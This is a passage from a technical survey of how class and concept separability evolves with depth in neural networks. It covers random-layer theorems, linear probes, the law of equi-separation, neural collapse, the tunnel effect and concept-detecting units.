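XOR meets the condition. When the inputs with the concept are the target, both target points are at (1, 0) before the ReLU, and the competing points are at (0, −1) and (2, 1). The target lies midway between them, so any half-space that contains it also contains at least one of them, and the measure is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. One best half-space is $-z_1 + 2z_2 \le -1$. Along its outward direction, (0, −1) has position −2 and (2, 1) has position 0. After the ReLU, both have position 0, beyond the cutoff of −1, and the measure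 rises to 1. The half-space $z_2 \le 0$ is equally good before the ReLU, but the ReLU moves (0, −1) exactly onto its cutoff, so the condition does not guarantee an improvement. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it can miss real improvements.

Wei and colleagues tested the condition on artificial points in a plane. The target class had 40 points clustered at the corners of a triangle. Of the 40 competing points, 16 lay inside the triangle, where no half-space could exclude them without losing a target point, so the measure started at 0.6. The layer shifted and rescaled the points and then applied one of the three functions. Varying the data, the shift and the scale gave 18,360 evaluations. In 8,202 of them, the condition guaranteed that all earlier exclusions would survive, and the actual gain was never smaller than the guaranteed one. In 5,841, the condition guaranteed an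 improvement even though the classes remained inseparable afterwards, so it can also detect partial progress.

For ReLU, the condition identified every new exclusion along the chosen direction. Even in the most favorable arrangement of the inner points, it identified only 26% of them for GELU and 17% for SiLU. The nonlinearity could also lower the measure. In the middle arrangement, ReLU did so in about 18% of evaluations, and in two thirds of these the shift was so negative that every point became zero. GELU did so in 4% and SiLU in 3%.

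These results apply to a fixed set of points and a layer with suitable weights. They don't show that training finds such weights, and the guarantees don't extend to attention, layer normalization or shortcut connections. In the first block of the trained vision transformer, Wei and colleagues certified perfect separation for only 7 of the 200 classes before the GELU and for 177 after it. The extra dimensions available after the GELU could alone account for much of this gain. Before the GELU, the activations of the 100,000 images occupy at most 19,200 dimensions, because an affine map can't add any. The GELU can spread them over all 76,800 dimensions of the expanded layer. If the points are in general position, Cover's formula implies that almost no labeling of 100,000 points is separable in 19,200 dimensions and almost every labeling is separable in 76,800. But most labelings are roughly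 balanced, while each class here has to be separated as 500 images from 99,500, so the formula doesn't show whether the extra dimensions explain the gain for these classes.

### Information and readability

The improvement seems to conflict with a basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. It implies that computing on data can't add information about anything else. For a label $y$, an input $x$ and a chain of layers with activations $a^1, \dots, a^L$, *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) writes it as

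$$I(y; a^L) \le \dots \le I(y; a^1) \le I(y; x)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* discusses this tension. A yes-or-no concept involves at most one bit, and no layer can contain more of that bit than the layer before it, yet probes often do better on later layers.

There is no contradiction, because mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, while a linear probe can only draw a hyperplane. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, compare this to decryption. An encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text for someone who can compute without limit, but decryption makes it far easier to use. They define the information that a restricted family of prediction rules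 $\mathcal{V}$ can extract from an activation $a$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(a \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid a)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid a)$ is the lowest average log loss that rules in the family can approach when given the activation, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y)$ is the lowest they can approach without it. The result is ordinary mutual information if the family contains every possible rule, but it can rise from one layer to the next if the family contains only linear rules.

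In the XOR example, with all four inputs equally likely, the mutual information is one bit both before and after the layer. For logistic regression, the usable information rises from zero bits before the layer to one bit after it. A straight line can classify three of the four raw inputs correctly, but no logistic rule achieves a lower log loss on them than assigning 50% probability to every input. After the layer, the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero.

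Mutual information often can't distinguish layers. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* points out that a deterministic layer with real-valued outputs gives different discrete inputs different activations, so the layer loses no information about the input, whatever its weights. The study therefore added noise to its encoders of 3 × 3 binary image patches. The information an encoder retained had a rank correlation of 0.97 with how well the best possible decoder recovered the patch, but only 0.85 with how well a linear decoder did.

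### What random layers achieve

A layer doesn't need training to make classes more separable. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, probes on a small, untrained network for handwritten digits had a test error of 8% at the input and about 2% after the random layers. The first ReLU contributed most of the improvement.

*Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) proves that a wide enough random ReLU layer can make any two bounded classes linearly separable if they are a positive distance apart. For finitely many points, the proof sorts the points by distance from the origin, farthest first. For each point, there is a hyperplane that separates it from all later points of the opposite class. A ReLU unit with that hyperplane as its boundary responds to the point and outputs zero for those later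 points, so the classifier's weights can be chosen one at a time. A random unit has some chance of being suitable for a given point, so a wide enough layer will probably contain a suitable unit for every point.

For 100 points in a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1, with the classes at least 1 apart, the first width bound of Ghosal and colleagues requires about 590 billion units for a 95% chance of making the classes linearly separable, and guarantees a margin of only about $10^{-221}$. Far fewer units would probably be enough. Their second bound replaces the number of dimensions with the Gaussian width of the data, which is roughly the average distance a set extends in a random direction. This width can be small even in a space with many dimensions.

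Liu and Yang's *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) obtains much smaller layer widths by using two random layers, under extra geometric conditions. Liu and Yang tested random networks on four thin ellipsoids arranged like the XOR points in 1,024 dimensions. Layers of 16 and 24 units separated the classes in at least 95% of trials, whether the data spanned 32 dimensions or 512, as long as the Gaussian width stayed the same. When the squared Gaussian width grew from 0.05 to 3, the number of units required in the two layers rose from 8 and 12 to 56 and 256.

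Adding units to a layer never destroys linear separability, because a classifier can give the new units a weight of zero. Adding a layer can destroy it, because the new layer's activations replace the old ones and can merge points or clip them all to zero. But a second layer can also combine the outputs of the first, which is sometimes necessary. Liu and Yang describe two classes of points in three-dimensional space. Every coordinate is either at least 1 or at most −1, and the sign of the coordinates' product is the label. These classes are unbounded, and no single hidden layer of finite width can separate them, but two layers can. One sufficiently wide layer is always enough for bounded classes a positive distance apart.

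Adding random layers doesn't always help. In another of Liu and Yang's examples, one class is a horizontal strip around the line $x_2 = 0$, and the other consists of two strips above and below it. All three strips extend infinitely to the right. Far enough to the right, each random unit is either always on or always off across the strips, so the whole network acts as an affine map there. It sends each point on the middle line to the midpoint of the images of two points from the outer strips, so separation fails at any depth, for the same reason as in XOR. Two chosen units can separate the classes, because $\text{ReLU}(x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_2)$ is the distance from the middle line. Random sampling has probability zero of producing these units, because their weights on $x_1$ are exactly zero.

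Zhang and colleagues present theorems on width and depth as evidence that larger networks are more likely to improve separability. But the theorems only give upper bounds on the probability of an improvement, and an upper bound can rise while the probability itself stays constant or falls. The researchers acknowledge that they could not prove the kind of bound they wanted.

None of this is specific to the concepts people care about. Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021), in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, note that their guarantee for two random layers also covers points with arbitrary labels, so a wide enough random network can separate a meaningless grouping of images just as it can separate stripes. Adjusting the weights doesn't necessarily make a given concept more separable either. When Zhang and colleagues pretrained a network layer by layer without labels, airplanes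 and cars were less separable in every hidden layer than in the original images. Training on the labels then quickly reversed this.

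## Why training separates the classes further at each layer

Training on class labels favors grouping inputs by class, whereas random layers favor no particular grouping. The readout can only separate classes with hyperplanes, so a classifier can't succeed unless its earlier layers produce activations that hyperplanes can divide by class.

### The pressure from the readout

Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy. For an input of class $y$, this loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class. A loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ means that $p_y$ is above one half, so the correct class has the highest logit. If the loss is that low for every training input, then for any two classes $y$ and $k$ the quantity

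$$(w_y - w_k)\cdot a + (b_y - b_k)$$

is positive for all training inputs of class $y$ and negative for all those of class $k$. Setting it to zero gives a hyperplane that separates the two classes at the penultimate layer.

This is a weaker condition than the one a concept probe tests, which is that a hyperplane separates one group from everything else. Suppose a layer produces one number $a$ per image, and three classes have the values −1, 0 and 1. The logits $-a$, ½ and $a$ classify all three correctly, but no single cutoff separates the middle class from the other two.

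The gradient of the loss shows how training reaches this state. The direction in which the penultimate activation would have to move to reduce the loss fastest is

$$-\nabla_a L = w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

This vector points toward the readout weights of the correct class and away from the average readout weights of all classes, with each class weighted by its current probability. The term $w_y$ is the same for every input of a class, so training tends to move the activations of a class in a shared direction.

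To compute the gradient at layer $l$, backpropagation multiplies this vector by $J_l^\top$, where $J_l$ is the matrix of derivatives of the penultimate activation with respect to the activation at layer $l$. In a nonlinear network, $J_l$ differs from input to input, so two images of the same class can have quite different gradients at an early layer. A change at layer $l$ reduces the loss only if the later layers turn it into better logits, so training does not directly reward linear separability at that layer.

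### Probe errors at each depth

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio measured how separability changes with depth in two large image classifiers. One was ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After each of its 16 blocks, they averaged each feature map over its positions, fitted a probe to predict the class, and measured the probe's error on validation images.

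| Numbers per image after pooling | Blocks | Probe error, first of these blocks | Probe error, last of these blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 94% | 88% |
| 512 | 4 | 87% | 76% |
| 1,024 | 6 | 77% | 51% |
| 2,048 | 3 | 41% | 31% |

The probes' error fell from each block to the next, except for a rise from 76% to 77% where the width doubles for the second time. The extra dimensions that pooling gives the later blocks could help their probes, but they can't explain most of the improvement, because 53 of the total fall of 63 percentage points occurred between blocks of equal width.

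For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio instead picked 1,000 random entries from each layer's activation, so that every probe had the same number of inputs. Before the network was trained, all the probes had errors of about 100%. Random layers had helped with handwritten digits, but they did not help with ImageNet. After two weeks of training, the probes' error declined smoothly with depth.

Alain and Bengio called the rise in separability "purely an indirect consequence of enforcing this constraint on the last layer". They also found its regularity surprising and thought it needed a deeper explanation. Labels may not be the only cause, since *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) reports that the separation of digit classes also improved over tens of layers in deep belief networks, which learn only to model the images, without labels.

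A deliberately faulty network shows that the pressure from the readout doesn't have to reach every layer. Alain and Bengio stacked 128 fully connected layers to classify handwritten digits, far too many for ordinary training to succeed. Adding a shortcut connection that bypassed the first half allowed the network to train, but after 2,000 training steps the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed layers. The second half could reduce the loss on its own, so the first half stayed unused, and the loss alone would not have revealed this.

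### A constant factor per layer

The readout's requirement doesn't determine how much each layer contributes to the separation. In principle, the early layers could keep their random weights while the last few produce all of it. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, compared two networks with about the same training loss and training accuracy, one of them trained with the weights in part of the network frozen. Separation changed differently across the layers of the two networks, so a low training loss doesn't determine where the separation happens. The fully trained network also had the higher test accuracy, 23.85% against 19.67%.

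In many fully trained networks, He and Su found a simple pattern. They measured the scatter ratio $D = \operatorname{tr}(S_W S_B^{+})$, the spread within classes relative to the spread between their means, on the training data after each layer. It followed the rule

$$D_l \approx \rho^l D_0$$

where $D_0$ is the ratio for the raw input and $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Each layer thus reduces the ratio by about the same percentage. They call this the law of equi-separation.

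The main tests used fully connected ReLU networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers, trained on 1,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. With three training algorithms, the correlation between $\log D_l$ and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1. In one 20-layer network, $\rho$ was 0.818, so $D_l$ halved about every three and a half layers and fell to about 2% of its initial value over the 19 layers before the readout.

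The pattern develops gradually during training. Before training, the ratio can increase with depth. Early in training, the first layers improve faster than the later ones, which then catch up. In the 20-layer network, the law began to appear after 100 passes through the training data and kept getting clearer until training ended at 600. More layers don't guarantee better final separation, since $\rho$ can move closer to 1 as a network gets deeper. On the clothing pictures, the 20-layer networks ended with a higher ratio than the 8-layer ones.

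He and Su also observed the law in the convolutional networks AlexNet and VGG. In residual networks, they found it only when they counted whole blocks instead of single layers, and it was less clear in the 18-layer ResNet than in shallower ones. They did not find it in BERT or in fully connected networks without batch normalization. Batch normalization rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance over a batch of inputs.

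The reported correlations probably overstate how closely a typical network follows the law. For each setting, He and Su trained networks with five or seven learning rates and kept the network that fitted the law best. A correlation close to −1 is also easy to get with few layers. If $\log D$ falls by 1, 2 and 3 over three successive layers, the last layer contributes three times as much as the first, but the correlation is still −0.976.

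He and Su suggest that an even division might be useful because it makes the total reduction less sensitive to disturbances of the weights. Suppose two layers together reduce the ratio to 1% of its initial value, and a disturbance adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ to each layer's factor. The product changes by about $0.2\varepsilon$ if the factors are 0.1 and 0.1, and by about $0.52\varepsilon$ if they are 0.5 and 0.02. An even division is therefore the most robust if the disturbance is equal at every layer, but He and Su consider that unlikely. The argument also doesn't explain why training would find an even division.

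Part of the explanation may not depend on nonlinearity. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that a closely related measure, $\operatorname{tr}(S_W)/\operatorname{tr}(S_B)$, falls at least geometrically with depth in certain trained networks without nonlinearities. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) analyzes how class means grow more distinct in such networks, again under assumptions about the weights. He and Su consider nonlinearity crucial to their law because linear maps leave their ratio roughly unchanged. But rescaling a single coordinate, which is a linear map, can substantially reduce both measures without making the classes any more separable, as in the earlier example of two stretched classes.

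Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, argue that as many networks break the law as follow it, and they identify what determines whether a network follows it. They trained networks on handwritten digits with a version of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by a slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 1 makes the network linear, and a slope of 0 gives the ordinary ReLU. They also varied the randomness of training by corrupting the data and labels, or by changing the learning rate, dropout rate or batch size.

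All four showed the same pattern. With strong nonlinearity and little randomness, the later layers did most of the separating. With more randomness, the layers contributed evenly, and with still more, the early layers did most of the separating. Test accuracy was highest when the layers contributed evenly.

To explain this, Shi and colleagues compare the network to a row of blocks joined by springs, with a force pulling on the last block. Each spring's extension represents one layer's reduction of $\log(\operatorname{tr}(S_W)/\operatorname{tr}(S_B))$, and friction under the blocks represents nonlinearity. Without friction, all the springs extend equally. With friction $\mu$ and spring stiffness $k$, the extensions satisfy

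$$d_{l+1} - d_l = \frac{\mu}{k}$$

so each spring extends further than the one before it, and the last extends most. Shaking the blocks reduces the effective friction, just as randomness in training evens out the layers. The analogy reproduces the observed patterns well, but nobody has derived the friction from the equations that govern the weights. It did lead to a successful prediction. A convolutional network whose later layers did too much of the work became more even, and more accurate on test images, when Shi and colleagues added randomness to its training.

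### Training one layer at a time

Separability in the middle of a network can also be a training goal rather than a by-product. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019) trained convolutional networks one layer at a time. They attached a temporary linear classifier to the first layer, trained the two together on the class labels, froze the layer, and repeated the procedure with the next layer on top. No gradient passed from a later layer to an earlier one.

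Steady improvement on the training data is almost guaranteed here because a new layer can copy the activations it receives. Those activations come out of a ReLU, and a second ReLU leaves them unchanged. The new layer's training loss therefore doesn't have to be higher than the previous layer's, as long as the layer doesn't reduce the image resolution and the optimizer keeps the best weights it finds.

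The improvement on new images was also large. On ImageNet, the share of validation images whose correct class was among the five highest-scoring rose from about 23% after the first layer to 79.7% after the eighth. The rise was nearly linear over the first five layers. AlexNet, trained in the usual way, scores 79.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a five-layer network reached 88.3% when trained layer by layer and 89.7% when trained as a whole.

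In a second version, Belilovsky and colleagues replaced the temporary linear classifier with a small network that had one or two hidden layers. Each layer then only had to make the classes separable for a shallow nonlinear network. In tests on CIFAR-10, linear separability rose more slowly over the first layers than it had with the linear classifier, but reached a higher level at the later ones.

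A layer trained through further nonlinear layers can leave two classes tangled if those later layers can separate them. Training the whole network at once gives the early layers the most freedom to do this. That fits the modest probe accuracy in the first blocks of ResNet-50, and it means that low linear separability at an early layer isn't a sign of poor training. The version with two hidden layers also nearly matched ordinary training. With it, the 11-layer network VGG-11 classified 67.6% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 67.9% when trained as a whole.

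### Neural collapse

Training often continues after a network already classifies every training example correctly. The loss still isn't zero, and the penultimate activations of the training data gradually approach a very symmetric arrangement. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described it in 2020 and named it neural collapse. For $K$ classes of equal size, with activations measured from their overall mean, it has four properties:

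1. All activations of a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means have equal lengths and form equal angles with one another, the widest that $K$ vectors can all have. The cosine of the angle is $-1/(K-1)$, which gives 120° for three classes and just over 90° for a thousand.
3. The readout weights of each class point in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The readout chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the activation.

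The fourth property follows from the second and third if the readout weights also have equal lengths and the biases are equal. The squared distance from an activation to a class mean is

$$|a - \mu_k|^2 = |a|^2 - 2\,a\cdot\mu_k + |\mu_k|^2$$

The first and last terms are the same for every class, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest dot product $a \cdot \mu_k$. Since $w_k$ is a multiple of $\mu_k$, that class also has the highest logit.

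Collapse goes beyond what correct classification requires. It lets a single hyperplane separate each class from all the others combined, because a class mean has a positive dot product with itself and a negative one with every other mean. Exact collapse also erases every difference between training examples of the same class, including differences in any concept.

A simplified model, called the unconstrained features model, shows why the loss favors this arrangement. In this model, the optimizer can choose the penultimate activations freely, with a penalty on their squared length. For a fixed readout, cross-entropy is a convex function of the activation, so replacing all the activations of one class with their mean can't increase the average loss. It also reduces their average squared length unless they were already identical. The loss plus the penalty is therefore lowest when all the activations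 within each class are identical.

The equal angles depend on limiting the size of the weights. Cross-entropy approaches zero without ever reaching it, so a network that separates its classes can always reduce the loss further by scaling up its logits. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, prevents this unlimited scaling. Once the lengths are limited, moving two class means closer together raises the loss more than moving two others further apart lowers it, so the loss is lowest when all pairs are equally far apart.

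Real networks can't choose their activations freely, because they have to compute them from the data. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, gave the first proof that training a complete deep network by gradient descent produces the first property. Their networks end in at least two linear layers. If such a network fits the training data closely, its outputs are nearly identical within each class. Any remaining spread in the penultimate activations must then lie in directions that the readout ignores. Weight decay makes the last two weight matrices $W_{L-1}$ and $W_L$ approximately balanced:

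$$W_L^\top W_L \approx W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top$$

The second-to-last matrix therefore produces hardly any variation in directions that don't affect the readout's output, so almost none of the spread can remain there.

The proof also assumes squared loss instead of cross-entropy, smooth activation functions, special initial weights, and a first layer with at least as many units as training examples. Standard image classifiers don't meet these conditions. ResNet-50, for example, has only one trainable linear map after its last nonlinearity.

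*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) covers more familiar architectures and both losses. It proves that the weights with the lowest possible regularized loss produce approximate collapse at the penultimate layer, and that the approximation improves as the network gets more blocks. The result applies to networks with layer normalization and classes of equal size. It doesn't show that training finds these weights, but in the paper's experiments with ResNets and vision transformers, deeper networks collapsed more.

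None of these theorems explains why the layers of one network approach collapse gradually. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) was early to report this pattern, finding that class means grow larger and closer to orthogonal with depth. The theory of the earlier layers is less settled. Some proofs extend the unconstrained features model to several layers and find that collapse in all those layers is optimal, but Jacot and colleagues also cite a 2024 result that it need not be. The conflict arises because weight decay over several layers favors activations that span few dimensions, while equally spaced means for $K$ classes need $K - 1$ dimensions.

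Another 2024 proof, for ResNets, does show that the measures of collapse improve steadily from layer to layer. It assumes that each activation moves through the network along a straight line. Súkeník and colleagues object that this can't be true in general. For example, if the activations of two inputs from different classes had to swap places at constant speed, they would meet halfway, and no later layer could tell them apart.

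### Where probe accuracy stops rising

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found in *The Tunnel Effect* that in many image classifiers, probe accuracy stops rising well before the last layer. They call the remaining layers the tunnel, which starts at the first layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% under a stricter definition. The table gives the tunnel's starting layer for three architectures, the first of which is a plain fully connected network. CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 are further sets of small photographs, with 100 and 10 classes respectively.

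| Network | Layers | Data | 95% reached at layer | 98% reached at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

The activations keep changing inside the tunnel. In VGG-19, each class contracts around its mean while the means move apart. The activations also vary in fewer and fewer directions, and in the fully connected and VGG networks the number of directions falls close to the number of classes. Much of the approach to neural collapse therefore seems to happen in the tunnel. This also fits Jacot and colleagues' observation that the nonlinear layers of their networks became less nonlinear as more were added. A nearly linear layer can compress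 a class, but it can hardly improve the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach.

A tunnel may seem to contradict the law of equi-separation, by which every layer contributes equally. Both can hold in the same network, because accuracy levels off while the scatter ratio still has room to fall. Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves of equal width along one direction, and each layer halves the scatter ratio:

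| Layer | Scatter ratio | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 69.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 76.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 84.1% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 92.1% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 97.7% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 99.8% |
| 6 | 0.0625 | 99.997% |

Every layer makes the same relative progress, yet by the 95% criterion the tunnel starts at layer 4.

The tunnel's length depends on how much capacity the task requires. When Masarczyk and colleagues made fully connected networks deeper, the tunnel still began at the fourth layer, so the extra layers only lengthened it. Networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels. The difference was modest in one set of VGG-19 runs, where the tunnel began at layer 6 for three of the CIFAR-10 classes and at layer 9 for all 100 CIFAR-100 classes. The number of training images mattered little. Residual networks had shorter tunnels than plain ones.

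On a harder task, the tunnel may disappear. Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50 were 61% accurate after the second-to-last block and 69% accurate after the last. The first accuracy is only 88% of the second, so by the 95% criterion no block before the last belongs to a tunnel. This difference from the smaller networks is consistent with the effect of the number of classes, but the images and architectures also differ.

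How separability changes with depth depends on the measure. In a 2026 study of a vision transformer, Wei and colleagues counted how many of 200 classes they could certify as perfectly separated after the GELU. Before training, the count rose from about 65 in the first block to between 101 and 111 from the third block on. After only 20 of the 200 passes through the training data, it had reached its final value of 177 in every block, so training removed the rise with depth on this measure. The untrained network had just as many dimensions after the GELU, so the dimensions alone can't explain the first block's increase from 65 to 177. Probe accuracy on held-out images could still rise with depth.

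The tunnel adds little accuracy, but the trained network depends on the tunnel's trained weights. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel layers of a trained VGG-19 to their initial weights, its performance dropped sharply. But shorter networks trained from scratch did about as well as the original, as long as they had at least as many layers as the original had before its tunnel.

The compression lowers probe accuracy on unfamiliar data. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100 that the networks had never seen. In most cases, the probe on the last layer before the tunnel was the most accurate, and accuracy fell inside the tunnel as the activations lost dimensions.

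A second experiment shows that later layers can make information harder for a classifier to use. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and tested the early layers from the second round on the first five classes. A new linear classifier directly after these layers reached 74.4% accuracy. When the activations first passed through the tunnel from the first round, a new classifier reached only 56.1%, even though that tunnel had been trained on the same five classes.

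## Concepts that are not the trained classes

A network can be trained to tell zebras from horses without any labels for stripes. Training then makes stripes easier to separate only if this helps the network tell the classes apart or happens as a side effect. Probe accuracy for a concept that isn't a trained class can therefore rise with depth, stay level or fall.

### Colours, objects and single units

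Kim and colleagues measured the held-out accuracy of CAV classifiers for concepts that were not among the network's classes. Accuracy was high at every layer for colours, and rose toward the output for objects and people. They offer these accuracies only as a lower-bound guide to where a network learns a concept.

The flat curve for colours may have little to do with learning. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that a linear classifier could identify an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. A red object raises the red values of its pixels, and random layers preserve enough of this signal for a linear classifier to use. The pixels contain no such simple signal for a dog or a person.

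Other early evidence comes from counting the single units that detect concepts, where a unit is one feature map of a convolutional layer. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level it exceeded at only 0.5% of image positions and marked the regions above that level. They then measured the area where these regions overlapped a concept's labelled regions, and divided it by the total area covered by either. They counted the unit as a detector for the concept if the result was above 4%.

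An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), includes a count based on human judgment. Raters described the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of a scene-classifying AlexNet, and other raters confirmed or rejected the descriptions. The table gives the share of units in each convolutional layer whose descriptions the second group confirmed.

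| Description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 38% | 18% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| Texture | 20% | 21% | 17% | 19% | 9% |
| Object | 2% | 9% | 28% | 33% | 45% |
| Scene | 0% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

The rise for objects agrees with the probe results of Kim and colleagues, but the fall for colours does not. The two studies used different networks, and their methods measure different things. Bau and colleagues showed the difference between the methods by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, but no concept became harder to separate linearly, because a rotation is an injective linear map. A layer with few colour units can therefore still encode colour in combinations of units, which a probe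 will detect.

The 4% threshold is also lenient. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that only a small fraction of units pass it even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors in the 2017 comparison. The paper adds that a match doesn't show whether the unit plays the concept's role in the network's computation.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, had partly addressed the second objection by switching off units in a VGG-16 network that classified photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The four units in its last convolutional layer that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off the 20 units most important for a class, out of the layer's 512, reduced the network's accuracy at telling that class from the others to 53% on average,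 where guessing gives 50%. This shows that classification depends on these units, but not that it depends on them because they respond to things like snow or trees.

The same network had units that matched 28 kinds of object two layers before the last convolutional layer, and 51 kinds in the last layer. Over the same layers, the number of object parts matched fell from 25 to 22, and the number of colours stayed at 8. None of the objects had a label in training. For example, one unit responded to airplanes, although the training labels named only places where airplanes are common, such as airfields and hangars. A cutoff on this unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

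When a network is trained on a new task, some of its units come to detect different concepts. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which has many dog breeds among its classes, and continued training it on scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 117 came to match a different concept. Two dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures, and a detector for white dogs became one for waterfalls.

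### Textures in a ResNet-50

Textures are harder to assign to a particular depth. *FastCAV* trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch. After each of the 90 epochs, it built texture CAVs at the end of each of the network's four stages, each time against 100 sets of random images. The CAVs' average accuracy rose during training and jumped whenever the learning rate dropped. The third stage had the largest share of learned textures throughout training, while accuracy was lowest in the fourth. The paper concludes that early and middle layers are more likely to learn textures than late ones.

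Individual textures behaved very differently. *FastCAV* ranked them by the area under each texture's accuracy curve over all of training. "Wave" ranked first at the end of the network's first stage and second after the second stage, but only 32nd after the last. "Lined" stayed near the top at every stage. A texture can fall in rank without losing accuracy if others overtake it. The ranking also favours textures that become separable early in training, so a texture that reaches high accuracy late can rank low.

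Another experiment in the same paper gave the opposite result for depth. In a pretrained ResNet-50, difference-of-means CAVs for textures were 98% accurate at the end of the last stage. Their average over five layers, including that one, was 89%, which implies an average of about 87% for the other four. Seven of the eight pretrained networks compared had higher accuracy at the last tested layer than on average over all tested layers. In the eighth, Inception v3, both figures were 95%.

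The choice of contrast images may inflate the late-layer figures. The texture images show a pattern that fills the frame, while the random images are ImageNet photographs, which usually show an object. The two sets could therefore be separable in a layer that responds mainly to objects, even if that layer doesn't represent any particular texture. But this can't easily explain why the results differ between the two ResNet-50 networks, because both experiments contrasted textures with random images. It remains unsettled whether late layers generally lose information about textures.

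### What complete collapse would leave

Neural collapse, the state in which the penultimate activations of each class meet at a single point, sets a limit on how well any probe can do. Suppose the collapse is complete, so that an activation reveals the input's class and nothing else. A classifier must then give the same answer for every input of a class. If a fraction $p_k$ of the inputs in class $k$ show the concept, answering "yes" for that class is right for a fraction $p_k$ of them, and answering "no" is right for $1 - p_k$. With $\pi_k$ as the frequency of class $k$, the best possible accuracy is

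$$\sum_k \pi_k \max(p_k, 1 - p_k)$$

This ceiling is an elementary consequence of the definition of collapse, not a published finding. It applies to every classifier, however complex.

A linear classifier can always reach it, because equally spaced class points can be split into any two groups by a hyperplane. Let the $K$ class means have length 1, so that any two of them have the dot product $-1/(K-1)$. To separate a group of $m$ classes from the rest, take $w$ as the sum of the group's means. The dot product of $w$ with a class mean is then

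$$\frac{K-m}{K-1} \text{ inside the group}, \qquad -\frac{m}{K-1} \text{ outside it}$$

The first value is positive and the second negative, so a cutoff at zero separates the group from the other classes. The group consists of the classes in which more than half of the inputs show the concept. If no class or every class qualifies, the best classifier gives every input the same answer, which a linear classifier can do with its bias alone.

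An example dataset has ten equally common classes. Every image in two of the classes is striped, as are 20% of the images in the other eight. The best rule based only on class answers "striped" for the first two and "not striped" for the other eight. It is right for all images in the first two and 80% of those in the other eight, so its accuracy is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 80% = 84%. Always answering "not striped" would be right 64% of the time, since 36% of all images are striped.

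The table compares stripes with two other concepts in the same ten classes.

| Concept | How often it occurs | Always giving the commoner answer | Ceiling under collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | In every image of five classes, in none of the others | 50% | 100% |
| Striped | In every image of two classes, in 20% of the images of the others | 64% | 84% |
| Facing left | In half the images of every class | 50% | 50% |

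A probe on collapsed activations identifies animals perfectly, because the class determines whether something is an animal. It does no better than chance at predicting which way an animal or object faces, since the class contains no information about that.

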